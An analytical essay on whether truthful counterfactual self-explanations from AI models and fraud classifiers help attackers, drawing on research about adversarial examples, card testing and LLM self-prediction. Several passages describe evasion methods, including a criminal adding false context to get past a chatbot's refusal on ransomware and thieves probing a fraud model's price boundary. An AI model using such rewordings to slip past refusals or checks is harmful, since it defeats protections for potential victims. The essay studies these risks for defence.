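# Truthful self-explanation by AI models and the attacks it can make easier

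## What a counterfactual self-explanation is and why it could help an attacker

A counterfactual explanation states how an input to a decision system would have to differ for the system to decide otherwise. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving these explanations to people subject to automated decisions. In their standard example, an applicant who earned £30,000 was refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. Language models can now write such explanations of their own decisions, which makes the explanations easy to produce. But an attacker could use a true explanation of what would have reversed a refusal to get past it.

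Someone tries to buy a £640 games console by card at two in the morning, for delivery to an address that is new to the account, and the bank's fraud model blocks the payment. The buyer asks why, and the model truthfully answers that the payment would have gone through if the price had been £499 and everything else had been the same.

A cardholder sending a present to a nephew learns from the answer that the card works, the account isn't frozen, and the purchase would have gone through at a lower price. The cardholder can then pick a cheaper console, or ring the bank and argue that £640 is an ordinary sum for this account. An engineer at the bank can see from the same answer that the model approves night-time purchases to unknown addresses if they cost less than £500, and may well decide that it shouldn't. A thief with a stolen card number can use the answer to get a purchase approved by keeping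 the price below £500.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes a loan application from the same three points of view. The honest applicant learns that she would have got the loan if her salary were €5,000 higher and she had one fewer outstanding loan. An engineer could use that explanation to debug the model. An applicant who wants to trick the bank looks for a different kind of change. She claims two more pets than she has, because the lender's model happens to count pets and the bank probably won't ask for proof.

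Payment companies already act on this worry. Stripe, which processes card payments for online businesses, has separate codes for an expired card and a wrong postcode, either of which the customer can fix. When Stripe suspects fraud, it tells the business to show the customer only a generic decline. The business can see more, because Stripe's record of a failed payment includes a reason and a risk level, according to its *Declines* page. At the checkout, nobody knows whether the person paying is the cardholder. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, recommends naming three roles separately: the caller, the data subject (the person whose data the model is judging) and the adversary. The caller is also the data subject when the cardholder pays. If a thief uses the cardholder's number, the caller is the adversary, who then receives any explanation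 meant for the cardholder.

### The basic terms

The bank's fraud model is a classifier, a model that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories, here "approve" and "block". Spam filters are also classifiers, as is a language model used to label film reviews as positive or negative. A query is an input submitted to a model to get its answer, so every attempted payment is a query. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists query access, which ordinary customers also have, among an attacker's basic capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

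Every possible payment can be treated as a point in a space, with one dimension for the price, another for the hour, another for the delivery address and so on. The decision boundary is the line in that space where the model's decision changes. For purchases at two in the morning to an unknown address, the bank's boundary lies between £499 and £500, but at three in the afternoon it may lie elsewhere. A counterfactual explanation gives a point on the other side of the boundary from the payment being explained.

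If f(x) is the model's decision on an input x, and x′ is the changed input, the counterfactual is valid when f(x′) ≠ f(x), meaning that the decision is reversed when the changed input is submitted afresh. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, require a new conversation for this check, because a language model that still has its earlier answer in context may give a biased answer. A valid counterfactual is minimal if it changes the input no more than is needed. In the example, £499 is valid and, to the nearest pound, the smallest price cut that works. £600 is not valid, and a customer who relied on it would be refused again. £50 is valid but far from minimal. The bank would have approved £50, but the customer would come away with a badly wrong idea of where the line is.

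The same thing matters in a medical example from Mayne and colleagues. A model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. Its self-explanation is that it would have predicted low risk at 110. If 130 would have been low enough, the statement about 110 would still be true, but it would give the patient a needlessly hard target.

Which change counts as smallest depends on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues, who also supplied a formula for finding the closest counterfactual, stress that several counterfactuals can hold at once and that the closest is not always the most helpful. Suppose the model that blocked the payment would also have approved the £640 console for delivery to the cardholder's home. The model's behaviour alone doesn't determine whether a new address is a smaller change than £141 off the price, so somebody has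 to choose a measure. The choice matters a good deal for security, since the thief can use the lower price but has no use for a console delivered to the cardholder's home.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Freiesleben mentions a turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle. The model must make an error, so an approved £499 purchase counts if the thief makes it but not if the cardholder does, because the bank is right to approve the cardholder. The thief's purchase is also evasion, which means getting an input past a classifier that should have stopped it. Gaming is a related trick in which someone changes what a classifier measures without changing what it is meant to detect. The invented pets are gaming, because they don't improve the applicant's ability to repay.

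Attacks on language models usually target refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse, such as a request for burglary instructions presented as a scene in a novel. Many services also put a safety filter around the model, a classifier that checks requests or the model's answers and blocks some of them. A counterfactual explanation of a refusal would identify a rewording that would have got an answer.

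### Who writes the explanation, and whether it is true

Two very different procedures can produce the sentence about £499. In one, an outside program changes fields in the blocked payment, submits each altered version to the model, and keeps the smallest change that gets the payment approved. Mayne and colleagues describe similar programs for text, which swap keywords (a "terrible" film becomes a "great" one) and test each swap. Because the program has already tested its answer on the model, the answer is guaranteed to be valid, at least if the model always makes the same decision on the same input.

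A self-explanation is an explanation of a model's decision written by the same model. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, use a three-step version. The model classifies a text, makes the smallest edit it can to change its own decision, and then classifies the edited text to check whether the decision changed. A chatbot that explains a decision to a customer normally skips the last step, so its explanation is untested.

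In a mixed arrangement, a language model receives a counterfactual as input and only has to put it into words. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) is about explanations of this sort, and its prompt includes the example of an applicant who would have got a loan with an income of $50,000 instead of $45,000. The model may garble the counterfactual, but even a good explanation is no evidence of self-knowledge, because the model can write it without knowing anything about its own decisions.

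An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model behaves, and plausible if it sounds convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, "We blocked this payment because of the unfamiliar delivery address" is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model would have blocked the same purchase to any address. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models' self-explanations tend to be highly plausible but of questionable faithfulness. One reason they give is that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its decision, without access to information about how that process ran.

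Counterfactuals have an advantage over other explanations because anyone with query access can check them by submitting the changed input and seeing whether the output is as predicted. Kalyvas and colleagues call a counterfactual that passes this check "faithful", while Mayne and colleagues call it "valid". "Valid" is the narrower and safer term, because a model can correctly predict that £499 would go through and still give a false account of why. A single check can also mislead because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a language model may answer the same input differently on different runs.

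Attackers have little use for an explanation that is merely plausible. A thief with a stolen card who acts on a false explanation gets blocked again and may lose the card. Self-explanations therefore become a greater security concern as they become more truthful, which is a problem for anyone who wants honest models. The thief doesn't need to trust the explanation either, because attempting the attack tests it.

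### The argument in five premises

Put carefully, the case for treating truthful self-explanation as a security risk needs five premises.

1. A valid minimal counterfactual is an input that gets the other decision.
2. Models can produce such counterfactuals about themselves.
3. The change can leave the attacker's purpose intact.
4. The attacker could not learn as much, as cheaply, from bare decisions.
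5. The resulting harm outweighs what the explanation gives honest users, owners and auditors.

The argument fails if any premise fails. Each premise may hold in one setting and not in another, so whether the argument holds may differ between loans, fraud checks and chatbots.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, but it implies less than it seems to. The other decision may be the correct one. The attacker may also be unable to get that decision by the time they act, if the bank has retrained its model or if a member of staff also reviews large orders.

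Premise 2 is a factual claim about particular models, and researchers have tested it on language models. If it is false of a model, that model's self-explanations are a poor guide for a thief, and equally poor for the customer and the engineer.

The two counterfactuals for the blocked console show why premise 3 matters. A thief who cuts the price to £499 still gets stolen goods, but one who sends the parcel to the cardholder's home gets nothing. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on defending language models, similarly defines a successful jailbreak as a prompt that gets past the defence and keeps enough of its harmful intent to draw out an unsafe answer. Changing a request for a poison recipe into a request for a bread recipe would get it past a filter, but the new request would be harmless. Changes that get a loan approved are often harmless too. An applicant who really does earn €5,000 more,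 for example, has become a better risk, which is what the lender wanted.

Premise 4 is the easiest to forget, because an attacker with an explanation can look dangerous even when the same attacker could do just as much without it. Oksuz and colleagues therefore treat the attacker without explanations as the proper baseline. The marginal leakage is the attacker's success with both decisions and explanations minus the same attacker's success with decisions alone, with prior knowledge and the number of queries held fixed.

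A thief who suspects that the bank blocked a payment because of its price can try £320, then £480 if that goes through or £160 if it does not, halving the gap each time. This finds the boundary to the pound in at most ten payments. The explanation gives the same figure in one sentence, and it also reveals that changing the price could help, which the thief may not have guessed. It saves about ten queries if the bank answers every attempt, but it helps far more if the bank freezes the card after a couple of blocked payments, because the thief may then never finish the search.

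Premise 5 requires weighing the help an explanation gives attackers against its benefits, which are real. Wachter and colleagues list three for the person affected: understanding the decision, having grounds to contest it, and knowing what to change to get a better result next time. Herrewijnen and colleagues add auditing and debugging, but caution that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The balance depends on the decision. Britain's data protection regulator, in guidance now under review (ICO's *Benefits and risks*), sees a stronger case for limiting what people learn when a model is used to detect wrongdoing such as fraud, and relatively little risk elsewhere. It advises starting from openness and justifying each restriction, which seems right for loan decisions but is harder to accept for detecting stolen cards.

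### Three kinds of attacker

The value of an explanation also depends on who receives it, and above all on how many queries that person can afford.

A single true explanation could help an amateur more than a professional. The least equipped attacker has only one try, like someone who has found a wallet, has already had one payment blocked, and expects the bank to freeze the card at the next failure. This person cannot test repeatedly to find which payments the bank would approve, so the last attempt would be a guess without the explanation but may well succeed with it.

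A patient tester can make many queries over a long time. Card fraud has a well-developed version of this called card testing, in which thieves make small payments to find out which stolen numbers still work. J.P. Morgan's *What is card testing?* lists rapid retries that change only one field each time as a warning sign. American Banker's *How Stripe 'teaches' tech to beat the payments fraud exam* reports that thieves move up to larger payments once the small ones pass. At the peak of one wave in 2022, Stripe blocked more than 20 million card-testing attempts a day. These thieves were checking cards rather than mapping a fraud model, but changing one thing and trying again would work for both. An explanation mostly reduces the number of queries a patient tester needs, and with it the chance of getting caught.

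The third attacker is a well-funded team. An interviewee in American Banker's *Card testing* described organised fraudsters as "almost like an enterprise", selling a service to other criminals, and another described groups that combine human labour with automation to avoid detection. Such a team can spread its queries over many accounts and pool the answers. It can also attempt model extraction, building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. One explanation helps little, but a few thousand could make the copy easier to build or more accurate. The team can then look for weaknesses in the copy without sending the bank another payment.

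## When an explanation is also an adversarial example

A lender computes a counterfactual explanation in nearly the same way that an attacker computes an adversarial example. This similarity is good evidence for premise 1, that a valid minimal counterfactual is an input that gets the other decision. It is much weaker evidence for premise 3, that the change can leave the attacker's purpose intact, because the other decision may be correct for the changed input.

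### The shared calculation

Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by solving this problem:

arg min over x′, max over λ, of: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

As before, x is the original input, here a refused loan application, and x′ is the altered one. The model scores the altered application f(x′), and approval requires a score of y′. The first term is the squared difference between these two scores, so it is zero when the altered application scores y′. The second term, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two applications. Minimising the sum gives an application that scores y′ while staying as close as possible to the original.

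The number λ sets the weight of the first term. If λ is small, the best solution may be an application that hardly differs from the original and would still be refused. The procedure therefore raises λ and solves the problem again until the score is close enough to the target.

To find a counterfactual, the method holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the input, whereas training adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser that could train the model seemed to work equally well for finding counterfactuals.

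For the distance, they suggest adding up the changes to all the features, after dividing each change by that feature's typical spread:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance between applicants' values for that feature and its median value. If it is £8,000 for income and one loan for outstanding loans, then changing income by £8,000 counts as much as changing the number of loans by one. Adding up absolute changes also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

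A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsense. Wachter and colleagues tried straight-line distance on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. The search moved one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to about 4. After they rescaled each feature by its spread, the averages stayed between 2.6 and 3.5.

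Researchers who attack image classifiers had been solving this problem for years. DeepFool, a 2016 algorithm, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its classification, which Wachter and colleagues call "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) write both tasks as one problem: minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ ≠ y, where f now gives a category and y is the original category. The attacker's version strictly requires reaching the target, but a very large λ has almost the same effect.

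### Meaning or error

Even if the calculation is the same, a sentence about income helps a loan applicant, while a faint pattern of altered pixels helps only an attacker. Wachter and colleagues point to two differences that could explain this. Attack algorithms usually make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a good explanation changes a few features. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world.

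Browne and Swift reject both answers. Other researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, and nobody would call that pixel an explanation, though no change could involve fewer features. Adversarial images have also worked after people printed them and photographed the prints with cheap cameras, so they can't be dismissed as impossible. Browne and Swift conclude that the two procedures are formally equivalent and differ in what the features mean to people. An applicant knows what a higher income is, but it doesn't help to tell someone that a picture counts as a "building" because of the redness of one pixel. They imagine a better explanation, in which the picture would have counted as a "car" if a unit inside the network that responds to hubcaps had been more active. But researchers can't yet reliably find such meanings inside networks.

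I think Browne and Swift give a good account of what makes something an explanation, but it is little help in deciding whether the explanation is dangerous. Self-explanations come in words, so nearly all of them have the kind of meaning the account requires. A thief can understand "the payment would have gone through at £499" as well as anyone else, and can act on it without any software.

For Freiesleben, a counterfactual is an adversarial example only if the model misclassifies it. An image classifier that never makes a mistake could still give a counterfactual for a picture of a 3, which might be a similar-looking picture of a 9. The classifier would correctly label that picture a 9, so it hasn't been fooled. A perfect classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.

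Freiesleben's definitions follow from this argument. A counterfactual to x is the closest input that gets a different decision, whether or not that decision is correct. An adversarial input must get an incorrect decision, but it only has to lie within a chosen distance ε of x.

The second difference is in how much distance explanations and attacks can tolerate, which is smaller but has practical consequences. If a rejected woman receives an explanation that changes both her income and her gender, when changing her income alone would have been enough, she would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her. An explanation therefore needs the closest point. Attackers don't, and may even do better further from the boundary, because those examples more often fool other models too. A thief who has learned that £499 would go through might spend £450 in case the bank adjusts its model.

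Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to produce sensible advice about loans but adversarial examples for images. Training images fill very little of the enormous space of possible images, with large gaps between categories. A search for the nearest image that the model assigns to another category will therefore probably stop at one unlike anything in the training data, where the model's answers are unreliable. Loan data have far fewer features, with simpler relations between them, and models tend to be more reliable on unfamiliar combinations of those features.

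Later work on images fits this account. Standard searches over pixels tend to find adversarial examples, so Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, search over a compressed description of the image instead, which keeps the result closer to realistic pictures. Training networks to resist small alterations can also help. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025), attacks on such networks had to make visible changes, and the paper treats the results of its own attack as counterfactual explanations.

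Instead of Freiesleben's criterion, *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses an older definition in which an adversarial change is one that people can't perceive. That definition suits photographs better than fraud. If only a model checks the payment, a thief doesn't need to hide the £499 price from people. The thief needs the model to be wrong, so Freiesleben's criterion is better for judging security.

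A truthful counterfactual explanation is dangerous when it leads someone to one of the model's mistakes, so the blame lies partly with the model. If the model were always right, every input it approved would deserve approval, and its truthful counterfactuals would be useless for evasion.

### How close the two answers are

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out when explanation and attack algorithms give the same answer. They began with models whose score is a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = w·x + b, and used straight-line distance throughout. The score of such a model rises fastest in one direction, given by the weights w. Wachter's method and DeepFool both move the input in that direction and differ only in how far they go:

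Wachter's method: (y′ − f(x)) / (1/λ + ‖w‖²) · w

DeepFool: −f(x) / ‖w‖² · w

If the target y′ is zero, the value at the boundary, the two steps converge as λ grows. (Pawelczyk and colleagues multiply the distance by λ instead, so in their notation λ shrinks to zero.) A third method, Carlini and Wagner's attack, takes a step c · w, where the attacker chooses c. This step is also the same if c equals (y′ − f(x)) / ‖w‖².

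In a made-up example, a lender computes a score of 3 × income + 4 × savings − 10, with both amounts in tens of thousands of pounds, and lends if the score is zero or more. An applicant with an income of £10,000 and savings of £5,000 scores −5. DeepFool would add £6,000 to the income and £8,000 to the savings, which brings the score to exactly zero. With λ = 1, Wachter's method adds about £5,770 and £7,690, which isn't quite enough to get the loan. With λ = 100, both increases are within £4 of DeepFool's.

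But the agreement depends on how distance is measured. If the lender adds up the absolute changes, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, and the two features have the same spread, the smallest change is £12,500 more in savings, with no change to the other feature. That advice is easier to follow, but it differs from the change DeepFool finds.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also derived upper bounds on how far apart the two methods' answers can be when their settings don't match. The bound for Wachter's method and the Carlini and Wagner attack is tighter when the original score is close to the target, so the explanation and the attack should be most alike for people who only just missed approval.

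They then compared C-CHVAE, which produces explanations, with NAE, which produces attacks. Both methods search only among realistic inputs. They use a generator, a model that turns a short code into a realistic applicant, and look near the original applicant's code for one that produces an applicant who gets the other decision. If they share a generator and C-CHVAE may change every feature, the two methods are solving the same problem. Their answers can differ by at most L · (r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are how far the two searches had to move from the original code, and L is the most the applicant can change per unit of movement in the code.

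The tests used three real datasets: Adult, with 48,842 people, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year; COMPAS, with 10,000 defendants, where it predicts whether to grant bail; and German Credit, with 1,000 credit applications. On each dataset, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression (a simple weighted-sum model) and a small neural network. None of the measured differences exceeded the bounds, although the bounds were looser for Adult and COMPAS than for German Credit.

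They also checked whether the methods changed the same features most, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two methods rank the features identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On Adult and COMPAS, Wachter's method had average correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 with the two attacks that move directly towards the boundary. The correlations between C-CHVAE and NAE were 0.90 to 1.00. Correlations between an explanation method of one type and an attack of the other type were lower, at 0.57 to 0.86. Which features changed most therefore depended more on the type of search than on whether the method was designed to explain or to attack.

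This strongly supports premise 1 for decisions based on tabular data, at least when a program computes the counterfactual. But the experiments let the methods change every feature, whereas a lender would normally rule out changes to age or race. Pawelczyk and colleagues also count whatever an attack algorithm returns as an adversarial example. Freiesleben's definition would require checking whether the altered applicants deserved their loans, which comparing algorithms can't show.

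Freiesleben predicted that research on explanations and research on attacks would merge. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses attack strategies to find better explanations for graph neural networks, which classify things partly by their links to other things.

### Improvement, gaming and removal of the harm

Premise 3 depends on what the change does in the world. Suppose first that the original refusal was correct.

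An applicant who pays off a debt after being refused a loan has made a real improvement, so the lender is right to approve the new application. Likewise, someone who deletes a threat from a blocked post has removed the harm, so the platform is right to publish the new version.

If a bank refuses a thief's £640 purchase of gift cards, the thief may split it into two payments of £320. If the bank approves both, the thief gets the same gift cards and the cardholder loses the same £640. This is gaming, because the smaller payments are still fraudulent. Of these three people, only the thief still gets what the refusal was meant to prevent.

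In Freiesleben's terms, paying off a debt or deleting a threat changes both the model's decision and the correct decision. When the thief splits the payment, only the model's decision changes, so the approval is an error.

Readers often can't tell from an explanation's wording which kind of change will follow. Wachter and colleagues mention a method by Martens and Provost that finds words to delete from a web page so that a classifier no longer labels it "adult". A site owner who receives the list could take down the pornography along with the words, or could delete only the words.

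Freiesleben describes work by Ballet and colleagues, who asked experts which features they considered irrelevant to a decision and built attacks on tabular data that mainly changed those features. A lender could use a similar list defensively. If an explanation includes advice to change a feature that the lender's credit officers consider irrelevant, the lender has probably found a weakness in its model.

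A change that works on the model may still fail in practice. Freiesleben gives the example of a postal service that pays €5 for each misdirected letter and reads addresses with an image classifier. Someone could add dots around a 0 so that the classifier reads it as a 5, but poor printing or a different camera angle could stop this from working. Splitting a payment can fail too, because the counterfactual changed only the price. The second payment reaches the bank minutes after the first, and a fraud model may count recent purchases. Improvements can also fail. By the time an applicant has earned the higher salary, she may be five years older, and the bank may refuse her because of her age.

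### Hard cases

Suppose a lender's model favours people with a savings account because past borrowers who had one repaid more often. A refused applicant learns from the explanation that an account would have been enough, so they open one but never put any money in it. Everything on the new application is true, unlike the invented pets in Freiesleben's example. But the past borrowers presumably repaid because they were careful with money, and opening an empty account doesn't make the applicant careful. The applicant has still gamed the model, though perhaps innocently, by following the explanation.

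Other facts would change the verdict. If having the account gets the applicant into the habit of saving, opening it was an improvement. If the applicant would have repaid the loan anyway, the refusal was a mistake and the second decision corrects it.

Freiesleben suggests treating adversarial changes as small changes to causally irrelevant features. The test here would be whether opening an account makes people more likely to repay. Freiesleben admits that this causal knowledge is very hard to get. Browne and Swift raise the deeper difficulty that a loan decision has "no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision". A picture shows a tennis ball whatever the model answers, but the bank's decision determines whether the bank considers someone creditworthy.

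That seems too strong to me. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but it does learn whether the people it approved did. It could follow borrowers who opened an account after receiving the explanation and compare their repayments with the model's predictions. If these borrowers default much more often than predicted, the advice has mostly led people to game the model. The comparison can't show whether any one applicant was gaming it, but it can show that the model shouldn't reward empty accounts. People also often argue for keeping decision rules secret because applicants can make easy changes like this.

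In a harder case, two people make the same request. A security researcher asks a chatbot how a particular piece of ransomware avoids detection, and the chatbot refuses. It truthfully explains that it would have answered if the request had mentioned defensive work on the researcher's own network. The researcher does do this work, and adds a sentence saying so. A criminal gets the same refusal and explanation, and lies by adding the same sentence.

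The researcher and the criminal send the same altered request x′, word for word, and get the same answer from the model. The explanation gives the researcher recourse, a way to get a decision that should have been favourable in the first place, while the criminal uses it for evasion. Freiesleben's definition assigns each input one true label, though it allows that some inputs have none because experts disagree or the input is unrealistic. Here the experts could agree completely and the text would still have two correct answers, depending on who sent it.

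The £499 console purchase has the same structure, since the bank should approve it for the cardholder but not for the thief. If the card number, address and device look the same to the bank in both cases, a better fraud model won't help, because its input doesn't show who is buying. The perfect classifier in Freiesleben's argument can't exist for decisions like these.

The designer also can't solve the problem by allowing only explanations that recommend honest changes. "Add true context about your work" is honest advice, but the criminal can add false context instead. Any rule based only on the text has to treat the researcher and the criminal alike. To tell them apart, the designer needs something the criminal can't simply type, such as proof of where the researcher works.

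## How well language models can say what would change their decisions

Premise 2 is that models can produce valid minimal counterfactuals about themselves. Language models from 2024 and early 2025 could usually describe some change that would reverse their decision, but they rarely found a small one. Newer models predict their own behaviour well in clear cases but much less well near the decision boundary, where minimal counterfactuals lie. Training can make self-explanations considerably more faithful, though, so the premise will probably become truer.

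### The standard test

Researchers usually use the three-step test from the first section, in which the model decides, edits the input and then judges its own edit. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), an early study using such checks, found that results depended heavily on the model and the dataset.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran the test on seven models and six datasets. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly works out the weight of a box of treats. The researchers then ask it to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. It raises the first quantity from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When the researchers give it the revised problem afresh, it answers 26. On maths problems like this one, most of the models produced valid counterfactuals less than 10% of the time.

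The last step needs a fresh conversation because a model that can still see the request for an answer of 25 may simply answer 25. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues measured validity with and without the earlier conversation in view. When the task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, Llama 3.3 70B's counterfactuals passed 99% of the time with it and 67% without it. On hypothetical decisions such as whether to grant a loan, the earlier conversation lowered the same model's pass rate from 90% to 77%. The figure for a fresh conversation is the one that matters to a loan applicant or a thief, because the applicant's next application and the thief's next payment will arrive without the earlier conversation.

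### Large edits that work and small edits that fail

Passing this test doesn't show that the edit was minimal, because a much smaller one might also have worked. Mayne and colleagues checked this for seven models, using tasks simple enough to test every possible input. In the income task, the model saw only a person's age and education, and the 80 ages and 24 levels of education gave 1,920 possible people. A second dataset contained 1,600 houses, which the model had to price above or below $1.5 million. The third contained 1,936 patients, who might or might not have heart disease. The researchers collected the model's decision on every input, so for any input they could find the closest one that got a different decision.

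They measured closeness with Gower's distance, which averages the changes to all p features after dividing each change by that feature's full range:

d(x, x′) = (1/p) · Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / rangeₖ

The distance is 0 for identical inputs and 1 for inputs at opposite extremes. The excess distance is the distance to the model's edit minus the distance to the closest edit that would have worked. Suppose the closest edit that would have reversed an income prediction makes the person 8 years older, and the model's edit makes them 24 years older. Ages range over 79 years and there are two features, so the excess distance is (24 − 8)/79 divided by 2, or about 0.10.

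Mayne and colleagues first asked models for any revision that would reverse the decision. On the income data, 97.14% of the edits did so on average, but they were much larger than necessary. The edits from OpenAI's o3 reversed the decision for every input in all three datasets, but overshot the boundary by an average of 16% of the possible range for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. To get a house priced above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest house available in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Across all models and datasets, only 2.89% of the edits were the smallest possible.

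The researchers then asked for the smallest revision that would work. Their prompt explained the distance measure and asked for an input just across the model's own decision boundary. Average validity fell to 36.30% on the income data and was about 20% for house prices and 27% for heart disease. The edits that worked were close to minimal, but only 14.9% of all edits were the smallest possible, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

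Share of edits that reversed the decision when the prompt asked for the smallest edit:

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 50% | 15% | 32% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 11% | 13% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 10% | 21% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 19% | 19% |
| o3 | 50% | 40% | 32% |

The models' edits might fail because their decision boundaries are unstable, given the variation between runs that Herrewijnen and colleagues point out. To check this, Mayne and colleagues put the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 wordings. Rewording the question changed the model's decisions only in a narrow strip around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings. Changing the distance measure or rewording the request for an edit also made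 little difference.

Poor arithmetic can't explain all the failures either. When Mayne and colleagues asked the models which of four houses was closest to a given house, o3 was right every time, although the models without step-by-step reasoning were right only 58% to 72% of the time. The likelier cause is that the models weren't predicting their own behaviour at all. In 30 reasoning transcripts, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances competently but treated the boundary as belonging to some other model, which it couldn't inspect. When the researchers gave it a six-step plan that required it to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits, its validity on house prices rose only from 21.44% to 23.34%. They note that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

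These figures are the best evidence about minimality, because the researchers knew the smallest edit that would have worked. But the newest models tested, GPT-4.1 and o3, date from April 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

### Size and prompting

Kalyvas and colleagues compared ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from about a billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) to more than 70 billion. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether one sentence followed from another. Larger models were much better at editing the text to reverse their own decisions. The correlation between size and the share of edits that worked was 0.87, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to that share. The trend has to flatten eventually, since the share can't exceed 100%.

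Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. The two results are compatible, because their smallest model already had 27 billion parameters and because film reviews are an easier test. Changing "terrible" to "great" will probably change the output of almost any competent classifier, including the model making the edit, so a model that understands English can succeed without being able to locate its own decision boundary. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured minimality by how much of the original text survived, without knowing whether a smaller edit would have worked.

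In one version of their experiment, the model first identified the words behind its decision and then edited those words. The explanations looked better, because the edits were smaller and fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as evidence, but the edits reversed the decision less often. Kalyvas and colleagues think the prompt pushed the models to pick words that resemble evidence, whether or not those words had affected the decision. Leaving the original decision in the conversation while the model wrote its edit gave the highest success rate in 12 of 20 settings. A company that chose between prompts by asking customers which explanations they found more convincing could easily pick a prompt that produces less faithful explanations.

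### Newer models

Tests of newer models mostly ask easier questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied ordinary self-explanations, which give reasons for a decision instead of an edited input. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Five other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

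(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score would be 6/20, or 30%. The actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had made the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger. So a model's own explanation contains some information about its behaviour that an outsider can't easily supply.

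But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that when the numbers were equal, its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve instead. Success didn't clearly improve with size among the proprietary models.

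*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own refusals, which is closer to what someone attacking a chatbot would want to know. Four models predicted whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, in several wordings, and then received the same requests in a fresh conversation. The predictions were correct 95.7% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 88.9% for GPT-5.2 and 80.0% for Llama 3.1 405B.

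The model's responses to most of those requests were easy to predict, because it nearly always refused or nearly always answered. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 79% on requests near the boundary, where the model refused some wordings but answered others. Under Gondil's definition of these requests, always guessing the model's more common response would score between 60% and 80%, so even the best model's self-knowledge added little there. A minimal counterfactual is also close to the boundary, and to write one the model has to find the right wording as well as predict its own response.

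Some models' confidence ratings were a good indicator of whether they were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 98.3% of the time when it gave its highest confidence rating, but GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 80% of its wrong answers.

Later models haven't clearly overcome the problem. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Claude Opus 5 was asked to write questions it would refuse, it produced far fewer usable ones than a method that generated questions from examples and screened them. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) found that frontier models have privileged access to their own tendencies, meaning that they can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. However, success on one task didn't simply carry over to another.

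### Training models to explain themselves

Privileged access matters for training because it lets a model learn from more than plausible-sounding examples. *Looking Inward* (2024) defined introspection as a model's ability to report facts about itself that nobody could derive from its training data alone. It found early evidence of this ability, though the models struggled to predict long outputs such as stories.

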